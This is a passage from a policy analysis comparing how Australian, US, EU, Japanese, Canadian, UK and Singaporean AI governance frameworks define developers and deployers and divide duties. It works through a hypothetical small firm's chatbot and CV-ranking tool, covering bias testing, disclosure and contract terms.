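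The Action Plan ordered NIST to remove three subjects, but it also helped to add the handling of AI incidents, which Australia had added in 2025. The plan prompted a workshop on the subject in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. Possible next steps include updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do.

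"SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" but left legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities and that some agencies still write "AI". NIST has been inconsistent too. It retitled a topic page from 2017 *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" at the end of September. In November, NIST asked for comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" usually means the extra ability people gain from using AI.

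The new term, "SI", changes nothing under the test for losses, because a company that did what NIST asked under one name would also do it under the other. But the November drafts use "SI" and the framework uses "AI", so a compliance manager who searches for only one term may miss documents that use the other.

### Usability and politics

A defender of the American order could say that an elected government is entitled to decide what its agencies recommend. If NIST advises companies to treat misinformation as a risk, they may suppress lawful opinions to be safe, and people disagree about what counts as misinformation. The framework is also voluntary, so a company that cares about the removed subjects can keep managing them.

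Critics can answer that removing a word from the framework leaves the risk in place. A chatbot that invents a returns policy misleads customers whether or not NIST mentions misinformation, and laws against discrimination still apply. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that deployers who rely on the framework may have to supplement it to keep protecting against these risks. The firm also expected state, local and foreign AI rules to keep applying to companies.

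Critics can also object to how the White House chose the deletions. NIST developed the 2023 framework with the private and public sectors, through a request for information and several public drafts and workshops. The White House did not first show that the three subjects had made the framework less useful for managing risk. If every new administration did the same, a company could spend years building its AI governance on a framework whose subjects could change after the next election.

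The motive for the Australian revision was better, since businesses had asked for something easier to use, but the revision was less open about what it removed. Americans can check the revised framework for the three subjects as soon as it appears, while Australians have to compare 116 practices with the new text to discover that the audit rule has gone. A list of deletions would have helped users more than the assurance that there were none.

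The two revisions may also affect each other. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre aligned its 2025 guidance with version 1.0 of the NIST framework and said that future versions would reflect international changes. In the current guidance, published three months after the American order, the centre tells companies to uphold diversity, inclusion and fairness, and warns that AI-generated misinformation could undermine elections. When NIST publishes its revision, the centre will have to choose between keeping that content and staying closely aligned with the American framework.

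## Who is a developer and who is a deployer

The new definitions in the 2025 guidance also changed some companies' roles. NewCo is clearly a deployer if it buys a finished chatbot, but its role is less clear if it rents a language model and builds the chatbot itself. Other countries' documents would give NewCo different roles for the same work, and they sometimes use the same word for different roles.

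### Six sets of definitions

The table below compares the 2024 standard with five current documents. It includes the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, because Australian firms that sell to Europe need to know their role under it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the Act's two main roles. Japan's definitions come from version 1.2 of the voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which the country's communications and industry ministries publish. Canada's 2023 code covers only advanced generative AI, and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) covers only security.

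| Document | Who makes the AI | Who puts it to use | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2024 | Developer: designs, develops, tests and provides AI models and components | Deployer: supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service | AI user: any person, organisation or other system that uses or relies on an AI system |
| Australia, 2025 | Model developer: prepares data, and trains, fine-tunes and tests models. System developer: designs, builds or adapts the whole system | Deployer: uses an AI system to provide a product or service | End user: anyone who interacts with an AI product or is affected by it |
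| EU AI Act | Provider: develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name | Deployer: uses a system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Importer, distributor |
| Japan, 2026 | Developer: develops AI systems, mainly by building and training models | Business user: uses an AI system or service in its business | Provider: builds AI into a product, service or process and provides it to others |
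| Canada, 2023 | Developer: chooses methods, collects and processes data, builds and tests models | Manager: puts a system into operation, sets its parameters, controls access and monitors it | None |
| UK, 2025 | Developer: creates or adapts a model or system | System operator: embeds or deploys a model or system in its infrastructure | Data custodian: controls the permissions for, and integrity of, the data a system needs. Also end-users and affected entities |

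In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted a company as a deployer if it "supplies or uses" a system to provide a product or service. A year later the National Artificial Intelligence Centre removed "supplies or" from the definition. The software firm that sold NewCo its chatbot was therefore both a developer and a deployer under the old definitions, but is now only a developer unless it also runs the chatbot for NewCo as a service.

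The definition of a developer became wider. The department described an organisation that "designs, develops, tests and provides" AI technologies. Read literally, this definition required a company to do all four, so it excluded one that built a tool only for its own staff. The centre's definition covers anyone concerned with developing models, systems or applications. It also separates model developers from system developers, which makes sense because they know different things. The company that trained NewCo's language model has never seen NewCo's returns policy, and the software firm that connected the two probably can't inspect the training data.

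The term "user" is more confusing. The centre treats an "AI user" as roughly the same as a deployer, so NewCo is the AI user and its customer is an "end user". A job applicant whose CV an AI system rejects is also an end user, even if she never uses the system. But one of the centre's practices is to have a policy on how to tell "AI users" about AI, and under its definition that would mean NewCo informing itself rather than its customers. Customers are still covered, because the practice also mentions affected stakeholders.

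"Provider" is the word most likely to mislead a company that works in several countries. In Japan, a provider comes between the developer and the business user, and builds existing AI into something others can use. In the EU, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name.

The Australian centre added a note that describes the EU term "provider" too narrowly, as an organisation that makes AI systems and distributes them for others to use. The European Commission also counts a company that builds a chatbot in-house and puts it into service for its own use. A company that pays someone else to build a chatbot can be a provider too, so NewCo could be one if it commissioned a chatbot and launched it in Europe as "NewChat".

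Only the UK code has a separate role for whoever controls the data. NewCo would be a data custodian for its order records, no matter who built the chatbot that reads them. The Japanese ministries left companies that only supply data out of their guidelines, and instead made developers, providers and business users responsible for the data they handle.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

EU law has an explicit rule for changing roles. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to choose between job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of 2026, a deployer, distributor or other company becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

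- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose NewCo buys a general-purpose assistant for drafting emails, and a manager in its European office sets it up to rank job applicants. NewCo would now be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had not changed the underlying model. The seller would no longer count as the provider of that specific system, but it would normally have to help NewCo with technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. This rule does not require that help if the seller had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

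The EU has delayed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, so companies have time to prepare. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

A chatbot that only answers questions about parcels is not high-risk, but its owner can still become a provider. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a company that modifies someone else's generative system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company is the provider of the new system, while the first provider stays responsible for the original. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

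### How much customising makes a deployer a developer?

Australia has no equivalent of Article 25. Instead, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre notes alongside its definitions that a single organisation may be a model developer, a system developer and a deployer at once. It also notes that whether an activity is development or deployment may depend on "the amount of customisation and integration" and on the technical and legal nature of the work.

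The second note is necessary because the two definitions overlap. The centre lists customising AI systems and integrating them with a company's existing systems among deployment activities. It lists adapting a system and integrating models with databases, filters and user interfaces among system development activities. If NewCo buys a finished chatbot and connects it to its order database, that looks like deployment, but connecting a rented bare language model to the same database looks like system development, even though the code might be nearly identical.

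One workable reading is to ask whether NewCo bought something that already worked as a system. This settles the database example but not every case. If NewCo rewrites a finished chatbot's instructions to make it push harder for a sale, that could be either customising or adapting. The centre sets no threshold and does not explain what it means by the "legal nature" of an activity.

The amount of customisation is also a poor guide to risk. A programmer may spend a week connecting the chatbot to a parcel-tracking service without making it more dangerous. A sales manager can add one sentence telling it to offer whatever discount closes the sale, and men may start getting better prices than women. A cautious company would act as the developer of any part it changed, however small the change, and at least retest it.

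Japan draws a clearer line for models. The law firm's Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026) explains that version 1.2 defines training as determining or improving a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that shape its answers. Putting examples of good replies in the chatbot's instructions is not training, because the parameters stay the same. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, does change them and is the developer's role. An auditor could usually tell from technical records whether a company had changed a model's parameters. But this line has the same weakness as the Australian note, because the sales manager's sentence changes no parameters either.

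### Six hard cases

The table below applies the current definitions to six companies. The results follow from the wording, and a regulator might decide some of them differently. The Canadian column assumes that each system is the general-purpose, generative kind that the code covers.

| Case | Australia, 2025 | EU | Japan | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer builds a customer chatbot on a rented model | System developer, deployer | Provider, deployer | Provider, business user | Manager | Developer, system operator, data custodian |
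| A bank fine-tunes an open-weight model for a customer chatbot | Model developer, system developer, deployer | Provider and deployer of the system; probably not provider of the model | Developer, provider, business user | Developer, manager | Developer, system operator, data custodian |
| A firm builds a tool on a rented model, only for its own staff | System developer, deployer | Provider, deployer | Provider, business user | Manager | Developer, system operator, data custodian |
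| A reseller sells a system under its maker's name and changes nothing | None | Distributor or importer | Unclear | None | None |
| An employee uses a consumer chatbot for work, with permission | Employer is the deployer | Employer is the deployer | Employer is the business user | None | Employee is an end-user; employer probably has no role |
| A travel agency builds an AI agent that calls other companies' tools | System developer, deployer | Provider, deployer | Provider, business user | Manager | Developer, system operator, data custodian |

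The retailer is a developer in Australia and the UK but a provider in Japan. It rents the model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. In Japan, the company that specifies the API acts as a developer, and the company that writes the code to use it acts as a provider. The ministries also made providers responsible for adding retrieval, in which a system looks up documents, such as a returns policy, before it answers. If the retailer uses an AI coding tool to write the chatbot's code, it is also a business user of that tool.

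The bank's model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. By training it further, the bank becomes a model developer in Australia, however little training it does. EU law treats the system and the model separately, so the bank is the provider of its chatbot, but fine-tuning does not automatically make it the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold for fine-tuning of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model, which few banks would come near.

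*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for making sure that a modification below that threshold complies. The original developer may know nothing about the bank's version, and the bank may have no duty to update the model's documentation. A later buyer could then receive documents that accurately describe the original model but not the bank's version.

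The firm with a staff tool has the same roles as the retailer in every column. A manager might reasonably think that a private tool has no "provider", and the Australian note on EU law would encourage that mistake. The Japanese result depends on an unusual feature of the guidelines, which allow a department to have its own role. The firm's IT department could be the provider and its engineering department the business user. This may be useful in a large company, where the people who build a tool and the people who rely on it may never meet.

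The reseller was a deployer under the 2024 standard because it supplied a system. It has no role under the 2025 revision, although it is still part of the AI supply chain. This could matter if the reseller is the only company the customer deals with. NewCo might report a dangerous answer to the reseller, but the guidance doesn't advise the reseller to pass the report on.

The UK code leaves out vendors that sell AI without developing or deploying it. Japan defines a provider as a company that incorporates AI into something, which a company that only resells AI has not done, but the accompanying chart also shows providers delivering systems and supporting customers. EU law has the best label for a reseller, which it calls a distributor, or an importer if the reseller is based in the EU and is the first to bring in a system that carries a foreign company's name.

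The employee's case is simple if the employer has agreed to their use of AI. The European Commission does not treat employees who act under a company's instructions and control as separate deployers. The Australian definition of a deployer includes individuals, but the centre notes that it is concerned with organisations' responsibilities. Under the UK code, an employee who uses AI to support their work is an end-user, whom the other parties should inform and protect. The employer might not be a system operator, because it has not embedded anything in its own infrastructure.

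If the employee uses the chatbot secretly, the labels are harder to apply. An EU deployer has authority over a system, which the Commission explains as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. The employer made no such decision. The exception for personal use does not cover the employee, because writing to a customer is part of a job. The Commission's guidelines do not cover secret use directly, but they count work on a company's behalf as the company's own use, so the employer would probably still be the deployer. It would then have duties for a system it did not know about and could hardly have tested.

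### An agent and its tools

Several companies may contribute to a single booking at the travel agency. The agency uses an AI agent, which is a system that acts towards a goal with some independence. Suppose a customer asks for a week in Lisbon. The agent checks rooms through a hotel chain's booking program, sends the hotel's replies to another company's AI translation service, and pays through a bank.

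The travel agency built the agent and offers it to customers, so it is fairly clearly both a developer and a deployer. The hotel chain has no role under the Australian framework if its booking program is ordinary software. Under the UK code it might be a data custodian, since the agent needs accurate information about free rooms to work properly. The translation company is the developer of its own AI system, and also a deployer if it runs the system as a service.

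It is harder to decide whether the travel agency is also a deployer of the translation service. Under the Australian definition it is, because it uses that AI system to provide a service. But the agency's AI agent may have chosen the service by itself, and nobody at the agency may have heard of it. The Commission does not require a deployer to have technical control, as long as it decides what the system is for and how to use it. One could argue that the agency made that decision when it let the agent choose its own tools. The agency could answer that it decided only to use an agent and decided nothing about translation. The first argument seems better, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by supervising its agent less.

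The AI Act does not mention agents, as the law firm William Fry noted, but the Commission's guidelines do. They make the provider responsible for designing an agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, even when it works through other agents. If the travel agency's agent asked a second company's agent to negotiate with a hotel clerk, the clerk should still learn on whose behalf the request was made. None of the role definitions specifies how the two companies should divide that responsibility.

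### Assigning duties by activity

One way to avoid these difficulties is to drop the labels and assign each duty to whoever carries out the activity it covers. Whoever fine-tunes a model would have to test the new version, and whoever connects a database would have to check that customers can't see one another's orders. The bank would not need to know whether it was a developer, a provider or both. Duties would also move with the work, so a retailer that took over its chatbot from a software firm could see at once which duties it had taken on.

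Japan's latest revision moved partly in this direction. The ministries' slides on the update, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), record that committee members questioned whether the existing roles still reflected reality. The old text was also inconsistent, since it defined developers as companies that develop AI systems, but a chart showed their work ending once they had checked the model. The ministries kept the three roles and allocated disputed activities to them. For alignment (making a system behave as people intend), they assigned further training of the model to developers, and filters and the safe design of instructions to providers.

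Assigning duties by activity has a serious weakness, though, because some duties matter most when nobody is doing the work. Suppose whoever monitors a chatbot must report its faults. If NewCo and the software firm each assume the other is monitoring it, nobody does, and neither has broken the rule. Requiring the deployer to monitor the chatbot avoids this problem. Labels also help a regulator identify which company to contact, and a small business can find its label more easily than it can compare its work with a long list of activities.

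Companies can also choose convenient labels for themselves. A retailer that doesn't want to test its chatbot can call itself a deployer and say that testing is the job of the company that trained the model. The EU's rule on high-risk systems limits this because certain acts change a company's role, whatever it calls itself. The rule combines the two methods and is probably a better model for voluntary guidance than a note about the amount of customisation. Whoever changes a system could take on the duties that the change creates, such as testing again. The deployer could handle duties that someone must always perform, such as monitoring, unless another company has agreed to take them.

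Companies can already do this in their contracts. If NewCo wrote some of the chatbot's instructions, a clause requiring "the developer" to test it is ambiguous, because NewCo and the software firm are both arguably system developers. They would do better to list the tasks and name the company responsible for each. They could include the reseller, even though the Australian guidance gives it no role.

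## How duties are divided between developers and deployers

A contract can assign each task to one company, but the companies still have to decide who should take which. Suppose NewCo buys a tool that ranks applicants' CVs for customer service jobs. A software vendor built the tool on a language model that it rents from a large AI company. If the tool ranks women too low, all three companies had some chance to prevent it, and each can give a plausible reason why another should have.

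### Four grounds for a duty

The most obvious basis for dividing duties is control, since there is no point in giving a company a duty if it can't do anything about the risk. Only the AI company can retrain the rented model, only the vendor can redesign the tool, and only NewCo can decide that a person will read every CV.

Another basis for dividing duties is what each company knows. The AI company knows what data it trained the model on, while NewCo knows what the job involves and who applied for it.

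A third consideration is cost, and economists who study law argue that a duty should usually go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If 1,000 employers each spend 20 hours on the same bias test, they spend 20,000 hours in total, while the vendor might run a better test once in 200 hours.

The last ground is closeness to the people affected. Applicants have probably never heard of the vendor or the AI company, so they will complain to NewCo. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) relies on this ground in its *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*. The guide's "managers" are roughly deployers. ISED considers them well placed to deal with risks from a system's design and operation because of "their proximity to the context of use", but accepts that they cannot fix every problem in the model.

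These grounds often support giving a duty to different companies. NewCo may be the first to notice that the tool rejects good applicants, but it cannot retrain the model. The vendor can test the tool once, cheaply, but may miss a bias that appears only when an employer asks for "continuous work experience". The AI company can change the model overnight without knowing that anybody uses it to rank CVs.

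Developers and deployers usually split the duty to test an AI tool. The developer tests it for common uses, and the deployer tests it for its own. This costs more than a single test and works only if the companies tell each other what they found, which is why many of these frameworks include duties to share information.

### Australia: from procurement advice to marks

In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources tried to influence developers mostly by advising their customers on procurement. For example, NewCo, a hypothetical customer, should find out what its supplier had done to reduce bias, then check that its own deployment had not reintroduced any. A supplier's promise would not relieve NewCo's managers of responsibility, because leaders "cannot delegate or outsource accountability" for how they deploy AI.

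Closeness justifies this approach better than control does, because NewCo can influence its vendor only as far as the vendor wants its business.

Guardrail 8 added information sharing between developers and deployers, in both directions. Developers "should supply" deployers with as much information as possible about a system's limits, test results, data, known biases and security, while protecting commercially sensitive information. The department applied the stricter wording "are required to share" only to deployers, who usually know less about the system. In 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre asked both groups to share as much as possible.

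The centre also addressed developers directly by marking practices DEV or DEP. It placed 17 marks on 16 of the 74 practices. "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI, and the numbers below follow the first edition.

| What the company should do | Where | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tell deployers and others about risks, test results, responsibilities and changes | 1.2.2, 3.1.3, 4.2.6, 4.3.2 | DEV |
| Build systems that people can understand, challenge, report on and control | 2.2.2, 2.2.3, 4.2.5, 6.1.2, 6.1.3 | DEV |
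| Use leading safety measures, and protect systems from new security and privacy threats | 3.3.4, 5.4.2 c | DEV |
| Train staff in safe development, and document the design process | 1.3.2 f, part of 1.4.1 c | DEV |
| Give deployers, researchers and regulators extra information about general-purpose AI | 4.3.2 g | GPAI DEV |
| Run safety evaluations that become more demanding as models become more capable | 5.3.1 | GPAI DEV |
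| Be open about the many possible uses of general-purpose AI | 4.2.3 | GPAI DEV/DEP |
| Tell developers about faults, incidents and unexpected bias | 4.3.3 | DEP |

Most of a deployer's duties are among the 58 unmarked practices, which apply to both developers and deployers. Only one practice is marked DEP alone. The marks are probably this uneven because the centre started from a text for deployers and mainly needed to show what it had added for developers.

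A company that searches the document for "DEP" will therefore miss practices that apply to it. For example, practice 5.1.4, on checking a supplier's tests, is mostly for companies that buy AI, but it has no "DEP" mark.

The DEV marks can mislead deployers too. The centre uses them for practices that are "particularly relevant" to developers, but those practices still apply to others. For example, practice 6.1.2, on ways for humans to intervene in a running system, has a DEV mark. NewCo might leave intervention to its vendor, even though the unmarked practice 6.1.1 calls for NewCo to maintain human oversight throughout the system's life.

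Leaving most duties with both companies helps with testing, because the second test may catch what the first missed. It works less well for jobs that one company has to do promptly, such as answering a rejected applicant. The centre's solution, practice 1.2.1, is for companies to document who is accountable for what, which leaves them to decide much of the division themselves.

### Canada's yes-or-no table

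ISED (2023) divided duties much more explicitly in Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI. It listed 18 measures and marked each one "yes" or "no" for developers and for managers, with separate marks for all advanced generative systems and for those available to the public.

Developers have 12 measures for any system and 16 for a public one. Managers have five and six. The four extra measures for developers of public systems are:

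- third-party audits before release
- published information on what the system can and cannot do
- a free and reliable way to detect content that the system generated
- a published description of the types of training data

Managers of public systems have one additional measure, on cybersecurity. Only two of the 18 measures apply to managers alone, who should clearly label systems that people could mistake for humans and monitor systems for harm after release.

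A company can find its duties in this table within a minute, which is a big improvement on the Australian marks. But a strict yes or no doesn't suit some duties. Every measure under fairness and equity, including testing for biased output before release, is a "yes" for developers and a "no" for managers. Going by the table alone, NewCo could buy a CV tool without asking whether anyone had tested it on women's CVs, although its general duty to assess foreseeable harm should lead it to ask.

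ISED filled part of this gap in its guide for managers, published in March 2025, according to the National Law Review. The guide suggests that managers compare vendors' bias test results across populations, and then monitor the system's performance for each demographic group. These suggestions are sensible, but the guide is advice on a voluntary code, and a company that reads only the table will not see them.

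The distinction between public and other systems also suits hiring poorly, because the number of people who can use a system is a poor measure of how badly it can harm someone. ISED added duties for public systems because more people can misuse them. Only NewCo's staff can open the CV tool, so it is not available to the public in the ordinary sense, but it can still keep an applicant from getting a job.

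The table is clearest on incidents, where each company handles the part it controls and the order of action is set. According to ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*, if a chatbot gives inaccurate health advice, the manager should notice and adjust its own safeguards where it can. If the developer may need to act, the manager reports the incident, and the developer records it and updates the system as necessary.

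### Britain's chain of named duties

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, and a line under almost every one lists who it "primarily applies" to. Eleven of those lines list both developers and system operators, the British term closest to deployers, which leaves the division of duties about as unclear as the missing Australian marks do. Only the principle on documentation lists developers alone.

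The numbered provisions under each principle are more useful, because most of them name the company that has to act. On testing, they form a chain:

1. Developers test every model and system before releasing it (9.1).
2. Developers should share their findings with operators (9.3).
3. Operators test the system again before deploying it, with the developer's support (9.2).

If a developer finds a security threat that it cannot resolve, it has to warn the operators, who then have to warn their users (3.2).

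The second step in the testing chain, in which developers share test results with operators, is the weakest. The government follows the formal standards bodies in using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and sharing results is only a "should". A developer could therefore meet every requirement and still leave the operator to plan its own tests without those results. The developer would have to support the operator's tests, but an operator could reasonably argue that this support is of little use without the results.

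The code covers only security, so it doesn't help NewCo with discrimination, but its method would transfer easily. A rule could require the vendor to test the tool for bias and the employer to test it again on its own vacancies, which would take no more words than a vague instruction to both.

The government wrote its code partly as the basis for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute published the resulting European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. The standard kept the British division of duties almost word for word. It added that operators who change a system can also be "providers" under the EU's AI Act, and it widened the definition of operators to include companies responsible for maintaining a system.

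### Singapore and the deployer's own staff

Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI proposes that companies allocate responsibility at the outset according to how much control each has. It compares this with cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each secure their own part.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers a longer supply chain of model developers, platform providers, system providers, makers of the tools that agents call, deployers and end users. Because duties could easily get lost among so many parties, the framework keeps deployers accountable for what their agents do, whoever built them. Deployers should settle their suppliers' obligations by contract and, where gaps remain, reconsider whether the risk is tolerable.

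It also divides the work inside the deployer, which the other frameworks mostly leave to the company. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for. Product teams build, test and monitor them. Security teams set minimum protections and try to break them, and staff who use the agents report problems. In one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore makes a "use case owner" responsible for whether an agent that drafts reports is suitable, while the people who use the drafts must check them. A company with 50 employees, like NewCo, may give one person several of these roles, but it can still write down which decisions that person makes.

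| Duty | Australia (2025) | Canada (2023) | UK and ETSI (security only) | Singapore (2026, agents only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Both | Developer | Developer before release, operator before deployment | Deployer |
| Monitor afterwards | Both | Manager | Both, but only the operator has to keep logs | Deployer |
| Inform people | Both | Manager, if people could mistake the system for a human | Operator, with the developer's help | Deployer |
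| Deal with a fault | Deployer reports it through a channel that the developer provides | Manager reports it, developer records it and updates the system | Developer supplies the fix, operator passes it on | Staff report it, deployer's teams respond |

### Who tests the hiring tool for bias?

NewCo advertises its customer service jobs and receives 80 applications, 40 from men and 40 from women. The tool shortlists 10 men and 6 women.

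This uneven split is only weak evidence that the tool discriminates. If the tool ignored gender completely and the applicants were equally qualified, it would still produce a split at least this uneven about 40 per cent of the time. NewCo has too few applicants to find out whether its tool discriminates.

The vendor might be able to tell by combining results from many customers. If 100 customers had the same result, the tool would have shortlisted 1,000 men and 600 women from 8,000 applicants, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The vendor would still have to check whether the men and women were equally qualified. It would also need to know applicants' gender, which customers may not have collected or may be unwilling to share.

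So the vendor should run the main statistical test, for reasons of both knowledge and cost. But a result for all jobs combined can hide a problem at one employer. The tool might treat men and women equally overall and still score women lower for NewCo's job, because the advertisement asks for continuous experience and the women are more likely than the men to have taken time off to care for children.

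NewCo can test for this without more applicants by making pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, or except for a two-year gap, and comparing their ranks. A few dozen pairs would take an afternoon. NewCo should use its actual advertisement and decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept.

The AI company is responsible for testing the underlying model and publishing the results. But a tool built on a fair model can still be unfair, as with NewCo's chatbot, so an employer should not accept test results for the model in place of results for the tool itself.

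The Australian guidance supports this three-way division. Under practice 4.2.6, developers test a model or system and give deployers the results, and under 5.1.2, every company tests against its own criteria. In Canada's table, if the code covers the tool, only the developer is responsible for testing for bias before release.

### Who tells the applicants?

NewCo should tell them, because it has their email addresses and decides what the tool is for. The advertisement is the natural place to do this, since people see it before they apply. Under practice 4.2.1 of the Australian guidance, NewCo needs a policy on how it informs people its AI affects.

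Under Canada's table, managers have to label only systems that people could mistake for humans. A tool that ranks CVs isn't one of these, so NewCo could use it without telling applicants and still do everything in the table. ISED's guide also recommends telling people when AI shapes their experience of a product or service, but it refers to "end users", and a job applicant may never use the tool.

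The vendor has to help, because NewCo can't explain a ranking it doesn't understand. An applicant who asks why she was rejected needs a better answer than "the score was 61". If the vendor can't supply one, NewCo should have a person read the CV again and give reasons for the decision.

### Who can stop it?

All three companies can end NewCo's use of the tool, with different effects. NewCo can stop using it immediately. The vendor can switch it off for every customer, and the AI company can withdraw the model even if NewCo is in the middle of hiring.

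NewCo therefore needs a person with the authority to stop the tool and another way to do the work. Reading the CVs by hand is easy here, since 80 CVs at five minutes each take less than seven hours. A company with 20,000 applicants would find it much harder to decide to stop the tool, and would probably be more tempted to keep a faulty one running.

One case study from IMDA shows how to avoid relying on an emergency stop. X0PA, a recruitment software company, requires human approval at the shortlisting and final selection stages. Recruiters see scores and the reasons for them, can override the ranking, and learn in training that the agents may misread unusual career paths. The case study includes no results, so it is unclear how often recruiters disagree with the agents or whether the recruiters are right when they do.

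Human approval can also become a formality. If NewCo's manager approves all 80 rankings in four minutes, she has spent an average of three seconds on each. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they override the system, since very fast responses and very few overrides may mean that nobody is checking carefully. A good tool would also produce few overrides, so NewCo could test whether its manager is checking by hiding the scores for some CVs and comparing her independent choices with the tool's.

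### Who reports a fault?

Suppose an applicant with ten years' experience and a two-year gap complains about being rejected. NewCo tests some paired CVs and finds that the tool heavily penalises gaps. NewCo should stop using the tool's ranking, reconsider the applicants the tool rejected, and send the vendor the paired CVs with personal details removed.

The vendor then has to find the cause. If its own instructions caused the penalty, it can change them. If the model did, the vendor should report the problem to the AI company and work around it in the meantime.

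Other employers may be using the same tool, but only the vendor can warn them because NewCo doesn't know who they are. Practice 3.4.4 of the guidance from Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre calls for developers and deployers to communicate about incidents and coordinate their responses, but the guidance does not spell out a duty to warn a vendor's other customers. ISED's table doesn't either, because a developer can follow it by recording an incident and updating its system without telling anyone what was wrong. A good contract would include a duty to warn other customers.

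### What the contract should cover

The contract between NewCo and the vendor should settle at least the following:

- **Tests:** which bias tests the vendor runs before each release, for which groups and types of job, and when NewCo receives the results.
- **Changes:** how much notice the vendor gives before it changes the tool or the model underneath, so that NewCo can test again.
- **Explanations:** what the vendor provides when an applicant challenges a decision, and how quickly.
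- **Records:** who keeps the rankings and the manager's decisions, for how long, and who may inspect them.
- **Faults:** where NewCo reports them, how soon the vendor responds, and when it warns other customers.
- **Stopping:** how NewCo can switch off the tool, and whether it keeps paying while a serious fault remains.
- **Data:** whether the vendor may train on applicants' CVs, and how NewCo gets them back or has them deleted at the end.

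The vendor also has to make sure it can keep these promises. If the AI company can replace the model without warning, the vendor cannot honestly promise NewCo a month's notice. The vendor should try to get the same notice from the AI company, and tell NewCo if it can't.

NewCo should keep the duties that only it can perform, including notifying applicants and making the final hiring decision. Even if a clause makes the vendor responsible for "all AI compliance", the vendor won't be present when the manager chooses whom to interview.

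### When "as much as possible" is not enough

The phrase "as much as possible" lets developers protect trade secrets, which is reasonable. A vendor that published its full scoring method could lose its business to a competitor that copied it, and applicants could write their CVs to exploit the method. But the developer decides what is commercially sensitive, and the buyer can't check that decision without seeing the withheld information.

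A better rule would separate how a system works from how well it works. NewCo needs the error rates for different groups, the test conditions and the known faults, but not the model's architecture. A vendor will rarely have a good commercial reason to hide that information from a customer, since bad results aren't trade secrets just because they are embarrassing. Where the details really are secret, an outside auditor could examine them in confidence and give buyers the conclusions.

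The UK government uses firmer wording. Operators must give their users guidance on a system, including its limitations and likely failures, and an external developer "shall provide all necessary information" to help operators do this. "Necessary" is also open to argument, but it refers to what the operator needs rather than what the developer is willing to reveal.

Evidence suggests that goodwill alone produces little public disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

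Part of the fall may come from the new questions and companies that the researchers added to the index. The index also covers only public information, and a large customer may learn more in private. But IBM's score is hard to reconcile with the claim that trade secrets make extensive disclosure impossible. Because the average score is low, a small vendor that relies on public documents often can't pass on what NewCo needs, even if it is willing.

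### Small buyers

Procurement advice works best for large buyers, which have the bargaining power to act on it but need the government's help least. A bank that wants 10,000 licences can demand a bias test, while NewCo, which wants one licence, will probably get a link to the vendor's standard terms.

Some of the official advice is poorly suited to a company as small as NewCo. ISED suggests procurement committees with technical, legal, ethical and business members, but NewCo may have only its head of sales and whichever other staff are available.

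Here the Australian DEV marks improve on the 2024 procurement boxes, under which a developer heard about many of its duties only if a customer raised them. Under the new guidance, the vendor should test its tool and share the results even if NewCo never asks. The guidance is still voluntary, so the vendor can ignore this practice, just as it could ignore a request from NewCo.

Small buyers have other options. Before choosing a vendor, they can ask each one the same five or six questions, while even a small sale still matters to the salesperson. An industry association could negotiate standard clauses for its members. A government department that buys the same tool could insist on a bias test and let the vendor share the results with other customers.

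If none of this works, IMDA advises deployers to consider another supplier, build the system themselves or narrow its use. Narrowing its use is the most realistic option for NewCo. It could use the tool only to sort CVs by the shift each applicant wants, and have a person judge them. NewCo would save less time, but it would no longer depend on a bias test that it cannot obtain.

### Open-weight models

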